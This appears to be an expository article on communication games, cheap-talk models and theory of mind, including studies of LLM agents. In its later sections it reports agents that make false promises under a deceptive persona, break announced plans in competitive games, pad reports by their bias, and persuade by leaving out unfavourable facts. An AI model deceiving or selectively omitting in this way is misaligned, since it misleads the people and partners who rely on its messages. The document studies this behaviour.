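When the players' only preference is for short messages, an order-2 Sender does no better with an order-1 Receiver than an order-0 Sender does (51.6 failures against 49.4). A new message such as UP-LEFT shows where the Sender's circle belongs but gives almost no information about where the Receiver's belongs, however carefully either player thinks about it.

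This changes when Senders prefer paths that cross the Receiver's square, because the Receiver can consider why the Sender took one path rather than another. Suppose again that the Sender's circle belongs in the top left corner and the Receiver's in the top right. Two of the shortest suitable paths are RIGHT-UP-LEFT-LEFT and UP-RIGHT-LEFT-LEFT, and an order-0 Sender has no reason to prefer either.

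An order-2 Sender works out how an order-1 Receiver would interpret each path. RIGHT-UP-LEFT-LEFT crosses the middle right square, the top right corner and the top middle square. The Receiver can exclude the top middle square, since UP-LEFT would have crossed it in two steps. It would have to guess between the other two and would be right half the time. UP-RIGHT-LEFT-LEFT crosses just the top middle square and the top right corner, so the same reasoning leaves only the corner. The Sender picks this path, and the Receiver understands it the first time.

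Order-2 Senders never failed in these simulations when the Receiver was of order 1 or 2. They could even communicate configurations they had never encountered, using messages they had never sent. This success depends on the Receiver knowing the Sender's preference. It does here because the players model each other by imagining themselves in the other role, and the simulation gives them all the same preference. A Receiver that expected a different kind of path would exclude the wrong squares.

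The preference doesn't help a Receiver that can't reason about it. With an order-0 Receiver, Senders that crossed the Receiver's square did no better than Senders that didn't (776 failures against 771). The path contained the information, but the Receiver treated the path as an arbitrary code.

### Mismatched orders in language models

Agents built on language models can run into the same problem. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Llama 3.3 70B that predict their partner's action at a set order of theory of mind before choosing their own. In the simplest test, two agents each pick A or B without communicating. Each gets five points if they choose differently and none if they choose the same. They play 15 rounds, see only each other's last choice, and start from a failed round.

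Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent responds to its partner's A by switching to B. An order-1 agent expects that switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. One agent has to switch while the other stays, so the only pairs that work are order 1 with order 0 and order 1 with order 2. Those pairs earned the full 75 points, and all the others earned none.

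The pattern also appeared in more complex tasks. In one, two agents had to pass each other on a small grid. Well-matched pairs needed about six steps, while badly matched pairs averaged between 23 steps and the 30-step limit. In a simulated kitchen where the agents made onion soup together, well-matched pairs averaged 44 to 51 steps and the rest averaged 84 to 100.

Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that predicts the partner's action at all three orders and follows whichever prediction has been right most often. With partners of a fixed order, it scored at least 70 of the 75 points. When two of these agents played each other, they scored nothing. Both saw the same history and adjusted in the same way at the same time, so they stayed miscoordinated. A version that picks among the three predictions at random, favouring those with better records, averaged 68 points with a copy of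 itself.

Mismatches matter less when a task has more than one good answer. The researchers added a third option, so that whatever the partner chose, two of the three choices succeeded. They also made the model's output more random. Badly matched pairs now averaged 41 to 66 points, while order-1 agents paired with order-2 agents, which should fit together, averaged as little as 47. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

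The agents' orders were built in here, so a more capable model locked into the same orders would get stuck in the same way. A model can choose its order only if it can reason at several depths. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average accuracy of four frontier models fell from 73.5% on order-1 questions to 20.0% on order-4 questions when the models were simply asked for an answer. People struggled too. Order 4 is deeper than any of the games described here requires, though. The paper also found that many supposedly higher-order questions in existing tests can be answered with lower-order shortcuts, so good scores may overstate how deeply a model reasons.

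### Signalling by surprise

De Weerd and colleagues note that people get more than 95% of rounds right when both tokens have the same shape, and infer that people consider their partner's perspective from the start. Buidze and colleagues offer the Surprise Model, the model of unexpected moves mentioned earlier, as a simpler explanation of how Senders compose their messages.

The model assumes that observers have two expectations. One is that a moving token will keep going in the same direction. It gives a step backwards a small probability λ and makes a step forwards γ times as likely as both sideways steps together:

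p(forward) = (1 − λ) · γ/(γ + 1),  p(left) = p(right) = (1 − λ) / (2(γ + 1)).

The other expectation is that the token will approach the Sender's own square, which the Receiver can see in this version of the game. A position d steps away from that square gets a weight of 1/αᵈ, where α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The model multiplies the two numbers for each possible step, scales the results so that they add to 1, and calculates the surprise of a step a as

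h(a) = −log₂ p(a).

So an unlikely step has a high surprise value. In the first group of players, the best-fitting values were λ = 0.10, γ = 2.14 and α = 1.84. The table shows the results of applying them to a token moving straight towards the Sender's square with two steps to go.

| Next step | Probability from direction alone | Distance afterwards | Combined probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
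| Forwards | 0.61 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Left or right (each) | 0.14 | 3 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| Backwards | 0.10 | 3 | 0.04 | 4.6 |

A Sender that only maximised surprise would wander around the board. The model therefore multiplies the surprise of each step by the points the players would have left if the Sender then took the shortest route through the Receiver's square to its own. It adds up these values over several future steps and usually picks the step with the highest total. Once the token has reached the Receiver's square, the model ignores surprise and moves the token towards the Sender's square. The points depend on where the Receiver's square is, so they also help bring the token there.

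Buidze and colleagues fitted the model to the messages of the 60 human Senders in their two groups and compared it with two reduced versions, one with only the expectation about direction and one with only the expectation about the goal. The full model best explained the messages of about 80% of Senders in each group. It also reproduced how often people made detours, zigzagged or passed through the Receiver's square. The Bayes factors were between 6.5 and 11.1, meaning the data were that many times more likely if the model and the Senders did not differ in these frequencies than if they did. Receivers' pupils widened more at steps that were surprising under the model, and their brain activity also changed with surprise. This suggests that Receivers notice such steps, though a Receiver who was trying to work out the Sender's intentions would probably notice them too.

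The reduced versions are weak competitors because each lacks half of the explanation. The more interesting rival is the model by de Weerd and colleagues. Buidze and colleagues left it out of the formal comparison because it has no adjustable parameters and they could not calculate how probable it made each person's messages. They simulated it instead and found that its messages differed from people's. But the game Buidze and colleagues used had a larger, four-by-four board and ruled out pauses, which almost everyone in the original game had used to mark the Receiver's square, so the Surprise Model explains what people do when that obvious signal is unavailable.

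### How people read the simulated Senders

In the second study, Buidze and colleagues had 40 people play as Receivers with four simulated Senders, for 30 rounds each. One Sender used the Surprise Model and the others used theory of mind of order 0, 1 or 2. Unlike the players of de Weerd and colleagues, these theory-of-mind Senders don't learn from failures, and even the order-0 Sender always crosses the Receiver's square.

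The order-0 Sender takes the shortest such path. The order-1 Sender assumes the Receiver will guess among the squares on the path, so it visits as few different squares as possible. Reducing the possible squares from five to four, for example, raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 25%. The order-2 Sender assumes the Receiver will compare the path with shorter ones, so it chooses a path on which the Receiver's square stands out as the unnecessary addition.

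People found the right square in 78% of rounds with the order-2 Sender and 67% with the Surprise Model, and did worse with the order-0 and order-1 Senders. They also responded fastest to the order-2 Sender, taking 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 for the Surprise Model, 3.0 for order 0 and 4.3 for order 1.

The Surprise Model was clearly a better Sender than orders 0 and 1, but the evidence is too weak to say that it is as good as order 2. Buidze and colleagues describe these two best Senders as comparable, though they differed by 11 percentage points, or about three correct answers in 30 rounds. They report the difference as not significant because p was above 0.001, although they had set the usual threshold of 0.05. Their Bayesian test also gave slight evidence against equality, with a Bayes factor of 0.64.

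They also argue that the Surprise Model's messages look more human, but the overall shares of zigzags and detours don't obviously support this. The model zigzagged in 66% of rounds and made a clear detour in 33%, while more than half of the human messages in the earlier study were detours. The order-2 Sender made detours in 83% of rounds. The boards may explain some of the gap, because in two thirds of the rounds with simulated Senders the Receiver's square lay on the direct route, a layout in which people zigzag more often. This is hard to correct for because the earlier article gives contradictory figures for its own mix of boards.

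### Whether players need to model each other

The two studies make a good case that a Sender can compose a readable message without calculating how the Receiver will interpret every alternative. The conclusion that players can do without modelling each other goes much further. Buidze and colleagues acknowledge that the Surprise Model needs an assumption about what the Receiver expects. This assumption takes little computation because it is fixed and the same for everybody, and it works because people share expectations about how objects move. Two software agents exchanging messages in an unfamiliar format may not share such expectations.

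The Receivers in both studies were also people, who could use all their own abilities. In simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, an order-0 Sender that crossed the Receiver's square failed 776 times with an order-0 Receiver and about 7 times with an order-1 Receiver. Nearly all of the improvement came from the Receiver considering why the Sender had chosen that path. The success of a simple Sender may therefore depend on a Receiver that reasons about the Sender's choices.

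The studies also tested how well people understand a message when they see it, not how a pair recovers from a misunderstanding. None of the simulated Senders changed its signals in response to the Receiver's mistakes, although Blokpoel and colleagues found that human Senders do. Buidze and colleagues also report that Senders in the first study of the Surprise Model adjusted their strategies to the Receiver's performance, and pairs in that study improved from about 70% correct as they played.

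The Surprise Model's formulas don't include the Receiver's last answer, so the model would keep producing the same kinds of path after a mistake. To fix this, the Sender would need both a memory of past failures and an assumption about what the Receiver had learned from them. The order-0 Sender with the UP-LEFT message makes such an assumption, but it is wrong.

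## What happens to communication when the players want different things

In the Tacit Communication Game, the Sender never gains by misleading the Receiver, because both players win or lose together. An adviser who earns a commission may well gain by misleading a client, as may a software agent bargaining with another company's agent. Economists study such situations with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, which shows how much a Receiver can learn from a Sender whose interests partly differ.

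### Why the Receiver can't believe a precise message

In the simplest version, the Sender knows a number ω, called the state, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The Sender sends a message, and the Receiver, who doesn't know ω, chooses an action a between 0 and 1. Their losses are

Receiver: (a − ω)²,  Sender: (a − ω − b)².

The Receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the Sender wants it to exceed the state by b. Both players know b, which is called the bias and measures their conflict of interest.

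Suppose a shop's sales program can calculate how powerful a computer a customer needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is designed to sell one that is 0.1 more powerful. If the customer believes the report, the program should report 0.6 when the right answer is 0.5. A customer who expects this will subtract 0.1. The program should then report 0.7, the customer should subtract 0.2, and so on without end.

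By the same argument, no code that reveals the state exactly can be part of a Nash equilibrium, however small the bias b. The Receiver would choose a = ω, so a Sender in state ω would do better to send the message for ω + b.

Vague messages can be credible even when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. Suppose a sales program wants each customer to buy a slightly more powerful computer than they need. If it can only recommend "basic" or "powerful", it can't exaggerate slightly. Recommending "powerful" to a customer with modest needs would lead them to buy a far bigger computer than even the program wants to sell, so it has a reason to tell that customer the truth.

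### How many intervals the players can tell apart

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the Sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the true state. The Receiver's best response is to choose the midpoint of that interval.

Let tⱼ be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals. A Sender in exactly this state must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise Senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. This Sender wants the action tⱼ + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

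tⱼ + b = ½ · [(tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so messages about high states are vaguer. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1,

and the largest whole number N that satisfies this is the greatest number of intervals the players can tell apart.

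For b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so two is the maximum. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and the Receiver chooses 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. A Sender in state 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of these choices.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The Receiver's average loss is therefore

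(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

Without any message, the Receiver would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Two vague words remove almost two thirds of that loss.

When b is 0.25 or higher, the players can't sustain even two intervals. At b = 0.25, a Sender in state 0 wants the action 0.25. That is equally far from 0, the action the Receiver would take if it knew the state, and 0.5, the action it would take with no information. So even this Sender, which has the strongest reason to say "low", gains nothing by revealing its state. The Receiver ignores all messages, and the Sender has no reason to choose them carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

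Babbling is also an equilibrium when b is small or zero, so even players with identical interests can end up in it. There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one to the maximum. Before the Sender learns the state, both players prefer the one with the most intervals, but the model doesn't explain how they would agree on it.

### A Receiver who takes messages literally

In these equilibria, both players know that their interests conflict. They are at cross-purposes if the Receiver wrongly believes that their interests agree and so mistakes a biased recommendation for neutral advice. Suppose such a Receiver does whatever the message recommends, treating any number above 1 as 1. If the Sender knows this, it reports ω + b and gets exactly the action it wants, except near the top of the range.

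The action is too high by b in states up to 1 − b, and too high by 1 − ω in the states above that. The Receiver's average loss is

b²(1 − b) + b³/3 = b² − ⅔b³.

This loss is about 0.009 at b = 0.1, less than a third of the loss in equilibrium, and about 0.167 at b = 0.5, twice the loss with no communication.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's loss in the most informative equilibrium | Loss of a literal-minded Receiver |
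|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.117 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

A Receiver who doesn't notice a conflict of interest can do better or worse than one who does, depending on the size of the bias. The literal-minded Receiver does better at every bias up to about 0.33. A Sender who expects to be believed has no reason to be vague, so the message contains the exact state plus a constant. Once the Receiver becomes suspicious, precise messages stop working and vague ones replace them, which hurts the Receiver more than the exaggeration did if the bias is small. But when the bias is large, a Receiver who believes the exaggerated message does worse than one who knows nothing about the state.

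The Sender benefits from the Receiver's mistake at every level of bias. At b = 0.1, the Sender's average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.0003, and both players are better off than if they had understood each other's interests. Communicating at cross-purposes is not a failure here compared with equilibrium, but it is a small one compared with honest advice, which would leave the Receiver with no loss.

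The outcome also depends on what the Sender knows. A Receiver who discovered the bias without the Sender finding out could subtract 0.1 from every message and be almost exactly right. Precise messages stop working only when the Sender realises that the Receiver is correcting for the bias.

Real Senders often face both naive and sophisticated Receivers. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, assume that a share α of Receivers believe every report and the rest allow for the Sender's bias, b. If the state has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the Sender reports ω + b/α. With b = 0.1 and one naive Receiver in four, every report is 0.4 too high. The sophisticated Receivers subtract 0.4 and learn the exact state, while the naive ones overshoot by more than the Sender wants. A bigger exaggeration would bring the sophisticated Receivers closer to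 the Sender's preferred action but push the naive ones further past it, and at b/α these effects cancel.

When the range has an upper limit, the Sender has too little room to exaggerate near the top and has to report intervals there instead of exact values. The part of the range with exact messages shrinks as the share of naive Receivers falls, so teaching people to distrust biased advice can leave everyone with less information. Ottaviani and Squintani point out that reducing the Sender's bias doesn't have this side effect.

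They also find that this model fits laboratory experiments, in which people exaggerate, some Receivers are deceived, and messages convey more than the standard theory predicts. However, Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, cite two of the same studies, one with "Overcommunication" in its title, as evidence that people communicate slightly less than in the most informative equilibrium.

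### What agents learn to say

Early experiments suggested that artificial agents learn to communicate only if they share a reward. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, suspected that the result depended on how strongly the agents' interests conflicted. They adapted the cheap-talk game to a circle, where the Sender's target is a random angle and the Receiver's target lies b degrees further round. The Sender sees its own target and sends one symbol, which has no meaning at first. The Receiver sees only the symbol and picks an angle. Each player's loss is the distance between that angle and its own target. At b = 0° the players want the same thing, and at 180° one player's gain is always the other's loss.

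Both players were small neural networks, each trained to reduce its own loss. For each of seven values of b, the researchers tried 100 combinations of training settings and looked for the lowest combined loss. Without communication, each player would be 90° off on average, so a combined loss below 180° showed that some information had got through. The agents communicated while the conflict was moderate, but conveyed less as it grew. Once the conflict reached about 120°, they conveyed little information, and did so erratically.

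The combined loss was misleading, though. When the researchers let the Sender send any number instead of a symbol, the agents seemed to communicate well even at 120° and 150° because the Receiver hit its own target almost perfectly. But the Sender missed its target by nearly the full 120° or 150°, when silence would have left it off by only 90°. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and count an exchange as communication only if both players gain. By that standard, the exchange with the literal-minded Receiver at a bias of 0.1 counts as communication, even though the Receiver is deceived.

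They also re-examined a negotiation game in which self-interested agents had failed to learn to use messages. In their version, when neither agent could communicate, the one that moved first took almost everything, so it had nothing to gain from communicating. Given a simple way to show or hide its proposals, it hid them. When they changed how the game ended so that neither agent could dominate without communicating, both agents used the channel and both earned more. The first agent had previously learned not to communicate, rather than failed to learn how.

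Condorelli and Furlan stayed closer to the original model, with six possible states and 101 levels of bias. Both players kept a running estimate of each choice's reward, mostly picked the choice with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time. In 1,000 runs at each level, most pairs ended at or very near a Nash equilibrium, and they conveyed less as the bias grew. With only six states, the players can communicate perfectly in equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1 and can convey nothing above 0.3. Between those values, they settled on the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. Below 0.1, they often fell short of perfect communication.

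In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, Receivers could end up worse off than if they had ignored every message, while Senders did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that this happens because the Receiver sometimes had several equally good actions.

More recent work suggests that learning agents need not settle on any equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a Sender that learns by trial and error and a Receiver that always knows the Sender's current habits and responds optimally. With no bias, the pair achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit in simulations with 21 states, even when the messages started out meaningless. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the messages' meanings never stopped changing.

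Calvano and colleagues compare the process to an escalator. In the lower part of the range, a Sender learns to use the message that belongs to a slightly higher state. This makes the message less useful to Senders in that higher state, who switch to the next one up. Eventually, hardly anyone uses the lowest message except by accident. The Receiver learns little from it and responds with an action near the middle, which attracts Senders in middle states, and the cycle continues. Yet both players do better than in the best equilibrium, because at any moment the messages are more precise than that equilibrium's few fixed intervals.

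The two papers may disagree because Condorelli and Furlan's players eventually stop experimenting, whereas the Sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* never does. The Receivers also differ, since Condorelli and Furlan's has to learn from experience, and a language that keeps changing is useful only to a Receiver who keeps up with it. A Receiver who adapted more slowly than the Sender would interpret new messages by their old meanings. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that this Receiver would get less information, and that communication might even collapse.

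In their simulations, a Sender that reduces its experimentation very slowly nearly always learns to reveal everything when interests agree, but the same schedule leaves it worse off when interests differ. A designer who doesn't know whether interests conflict therefore can't choose a schedule that suits both cases.

### What language models say

Language models don't have to invent a code, since they can state a number. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Sender's role, along with the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models usually reported the exact state plus their bias (ω + b). At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At b = 0.12, where an equilibrium allows only two intervals, their messages scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the exact state), compared with 0.18 for the best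 equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format. The results hardly changed whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

A Sender should report ω + b if the Receiver takes messages literally. In this experiment, however, the Receiver was a statistical program that the researchers had fitted to each model's messages, so it could remove the exaggeration. The models revealed almost all their information and gained nothing by adding the bias b.

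The models would have done worse by playing the equilibrium. At b = 0.12, the Sender lost about 0.014 on average by fully revealing the state to this Receiver, and would have lost 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. When told how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. Because revealing the state was the better strategy here, the results don't show how these models would behave if being vague were better. They also don't show that the models are safe advisers for a user who takes the number at face value, since that user's decision would be off by b.

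Cheap talk can also be about what an agent intends to do. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents carried about half a bit of information about the sender's next action, where one bit is enough to determine a choice between two equally likely options. Messages from agents with a deceptive persona carried 0.02 bits. These agents made false promises most of the time, whether or not they went on to cooperate, so their promises gave the partner almost no information. Trust declined, and both players ended up refusing to cooperate.

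Agents can break their word without being given a deceptive persona. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' announcements in a competitive game with what they did next. It found that 44% of announcements were false when the rules didn't permit lying and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and then attacked another. The paper counts such mismatches as deception, but an agent may instead have changed its plan or forgotten it. Yao and colleagues saw models in a game lose track of commitments they had much to gain by keeping.

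### Signals that are expensive to fake

Cheap talk fails completely if every possible Sender wants the same response. The essay *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* imagines a gazelle and a cheetah connected by telegraph. Any gazelle would like to report that it is too fast to catch, so the cheetah has no reason to learn the code. But a gazelle can leap high with stiff legs, which a weak or injured one can't do as well.

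Suppose being left alone is worth v to any gazelle, and the leap costs a fast gazelle c₁ and a slow one c₂. The leap identifies the fast ones if

c₁ < v < c₂.

If the loss from leaping were less than v for both kinds, they would all leap, and if it were more than v for both, none would. A signal can therefore be informative only if sending it causes a greater loss to those who would be lying, and a large loss alone is not enough.

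*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this for a model in which one side tries to reassure the other. Every type of Sender wants the Receiver to cooperate, so free messages convey nothing. An arbitrarily small difference in cost between the types is enough for messages to convey some information.

Partly shared interests can support partly informative messages, so the requirement is less strict than the essay's title suggests. In the cheap-talk model with b = 0.1, interests differ and messages are free, yet the Receiver avoids most of the loss. Messages remain informative because Senders in different states want different actions. The sales program would like to sell everyone a slightly better computer, but which computer depends on the customer, whereas all gazelles want the cheetah to stay away.

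Honest signals don't have to be costly, either. According to the essay, Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom pointed out that only departures from the convention need to be. If a community punishes liars, its honest members can communicate at no cost. Legal penalties, the effort of forging evidence and moral scruples can all make lying costly. Ottaviani and Squintani observe that naive Receivers can too, because exaggerating to someone who takes every message at face value can push that person further than the Sender wants.

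*The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Sobel that a Sender may communicate more honestly over repeated encounters to build credibility. This requires the Receiver to find out later whether the message was true and to recognise the Sender next time. Neither is certain with software agents, which an operator can easily replace or rename. The paper also cites work by Holmström in which the effect of a concern for reputation depends on how well the players' incentives align, so that concern doesn't always help the Receiver.

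Verification changes the game more thoroughly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a Sender can withhold information but can't lie, so silence becomes suspicious. A seller with the best possible product will prove it, so buyers assume that a silent seller has something worse. The seller with the next best product then has a reason to prove its quality too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn, until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosure.

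Language models don't fully follow this logic. *Verification Required* (2026) had one model try to persuade another under different rules. Under full disclosure, the Sender largely stopped making things up but left out unfavourable facts instead. The Receiver's judgement was best under disclosure, worse when only some claims were verifiable, and worst under cheap talk. Another Sender in the study relied so heavily on omission that Receivers grew sceptical and were harder to persuade.

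A Receiver can verify some things, such as a product's specifications. What a Sender wants is much harder to verify, so Receivers often have to infer it from what the Sender says and does.

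## What happens when a player misjudges the other's aim

A Receiver who can't verify what a Sender wants can still weigh up the possibilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each aim the Sender might have:

P(aim | signal) = P(signal | aim) · P(aim) / P(signal).

P(aim) is the prior, the probability that the Receiver assigned to this aim before seeing the signal. P(signal | aim) is the likelihood, the probability that a Sender with this aim would send this signal. P(signal) is the same for every aim and only scales the results so that they add to 1. The Receiver can go wrong by starting with a bad prior or by misjudging how a Sender with a given aim would behave. Overlooking the true aim amounts to giving it a prior of 0.

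Suppose a Sender puts a mark on a box. The mark means either "target" (open this box) or "avoid", and the Receiver gives these aims priors of 0.95 and 0.05. A Sender with either aim would be equally likely to make the mark, so the mark alone doesn't change these numbers, and the Receiver opens the box. This fails with probability 0.1 if the mark means "target", perhaps because the lid sticks, and with probability 0.9 if it means "avoid". After one failure, the Receiver's belief in "target" should be

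(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68.

If the Receiver opens another marked box and fails again, the belief drops to 0.19, and "avoid" becomes the better guess. The table shows how much longer this takes with a stronger prior.

| Prior for "target" | After one failure | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
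| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the Receiver's prior on "target" is 1, its belief never falls, because "avoid" starts at 0 and multiplication can't raise it. The Receiver will attribute every failure to bad luck. A program can end up with this prior unintentionally if its designer never listed "avoid" as a possible meaning.

### How people change the meaning of a mark

The example assumes that the mark keeps its meaning from one round to the next. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) found in *Instantaneous Conventions* that people can reverse a mark's meaning between rounds without discussing it. Their players looked at the same computer-generated scene from opposite sides. It contained three boxes, each with a banana or a scorpion that only the Sender could see. The Sender could put tokens on the boxes, and the Receiver then opened boxes, using one axe for each. Both wanted as many bananas as possible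 and no scorpions. Shadows on the ground showed how many bananas and scorpions there were, but not which boxes they were in. In some rounds, a wall hid the shadows from the Receiver.

When there was one banana and the Sender had one token, the Sender almost always marked the banana. Other rounds had two bananas and one scorpion. If a Sender with one token marked a banana, the Receiver would have to guess where the other was. Marking the scorpion would reveal both bananas, but only if the Receiver knew there was just one scorpion. It had no advantage if the Receiver had only one axe and so could open only one box.

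| Two bananas and one scorpion | Senders marked the scorpion, live game | Senders marked the scorpion, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes, shadows visible to both | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes, shadows visible to both | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, wall in front of the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe, shadows visible to both | 32% | 38% |

In the live game, 22 students played 64 rounds and changed partners after each. Marking the scorpion was already the most common choice the first time it made sense, and Receivers mostly understood it, so the players can't have learned it gradually as a code. Misyak and colleagues conclude that both players work out which convention fits the situation they can both see. In Bayesian terms, the shadows, tokens and axes change the prior probability of each aim.

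In nearly half of the rounds with a wall, Senders marked the scorpion even though the Receiver couldn't know how many bananas there were. They may have forgotten what the Receiver could see, or taken a gamble.

The second experiment removed all interaction. Sixteen students placed tokens, and sixteen others interpreted them on another day without finding out what was in the boxes. When there was one token, two axes and no wall, Receivers opened both unmarked boxes 45% of the time and took the mark to mean a banana 33% of the time. Senders had marked the scorpion in 56% of these rounds and a banana in 42%. If their choices were independent, Senders and Receivers would have followed opposite conventions about 37% of the time and the same one about 39% of the time, even though they had the same goal and saw the same scene.

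### Models that assume a cooperative partner

*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) explains the changing marks with the theory of virtual bargaining. Players imagine what they would agree on if they could discuss the problem, and if the answer is obvious to both, they act as though they had agreed on it. With three boxes and one banana, there are six ways to match the token's position to the banana's. All six would work, but nobody would propose anything more complicated than putting the token on the banana. With two bananas and one scorpion, the players would agree to mark the scorpion.

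The imagined agreement has to rest on common ground. Chater describes a woman at a crowded conference who sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures across the room. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there, because both know that new arrivals have to register and that the crowd hides the desk. In an empty room, with the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look like a bossy order to register. If the colleague has already registered, she can correct the woman's mistake by holding up her conference pack.

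Now suppose the woman was gesturing to somebody standing behind her colleague. The colleague smiles, sets off and finds the desk. She was not the intended Receiver and misjudged the gesture's aim, but the mistake helped her. The two women are at cross-purposes without a cross-purpose failure, although Chater expects both to be embarrassed if they notice.

The consequences are worse if the Receiver relies on the imagined agreement and the Sender is hostile, because the Sender can put the token on a box containing a scorpion and the Receiver will open it. Like the driver deceived by a "just passing" signal, this Receiver understands the message and is wrong only about why the Sender sent it.

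Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, build cooperation more deeply into their model, the "Imagined We". Each player imagines a single mind that directs both players as if they were its limbs, and interprets a signal by asking what this shared mind must want. The Receiver first infers the goal:

P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) · P(goal),

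where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the likelihood depends on whether the signal is true of the goal. Each goal then makes some actions sensible for the pair, so the signal also predicts an action a:

P(a | signal) = Σ P(a | goal) · P(goal | signal),

with the sum running over all goals. The Sender knows the true goal and calculates how good these predicted actions would be on average. The better a signal scores, the more likely the Sender is to choose it.

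In the simulations, two players had to reach a target item on a grid, and only the Sender knew which item it was. Success earned the pair eight points, and every step by either player lost them one. The Sender could fetch the item, name its colour or its shape, or give up. Suppose two items are red, a circle and a square, both four steps from the Receiver. The circle is two steps from the Sender and the square is six. If the target were the circle, a cooperative Sender would fetch it, because the pair would gain 8 − 2 = 6 points that way and only 4 if the Receiver went. When the Sender says "red", the Receiver can therefore conclude that the target is the square.

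Toddlers seem to reason along these lines. In an experiment that Stacy and colleagues cite, an adult asked for help when two identical objects were equally far from the child. The children more often brought the object farther from the adult when the adult's hands were free than when they were full.

With nine items on the grid, any single word fitted at least two of them. In the simulated rounds where asking for help was the best plan, pairs using the Imagined We still earned 71.5% of what a pair with perfect information would have earned. Pairs earned 3.7% when the Receiver considered only the choice of word, and 19.4% when the Receiver considered only who was better placed to fetch each item.

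These simulations contain only cooperative players, so they don't show what happens when a player wrongly assumes the other is cooperative. In the example with the two red items, if the Sender is a robot with a low battery that would rather not move at all, it says "red" for the circle as well as the square. A Receiver who doesn't know about this preference walks to the square every time, so the pair loses four points instead of gaining six whenever the target is the circle. A Receiver who guessed between the two red items would at least reach the circle half the time.

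The players also have to agree on how much to read into a word. The worst-performing pair that Stacy and colleagues tested combined a Sender that reasoned at order 2 with a Receiver that took words literally.

### When an action isn't meant as a signal

Players who share a goal can also misjudge whether an action is meant to inform them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a robot that must infer what a person wants from the person's actions. Some people simply pursue their goal, while others choose actions to teach the robot about it.

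In one example, the robot knows that it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but a person who wants to teach the robot will always cross the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not allowed, both will use the pavement.

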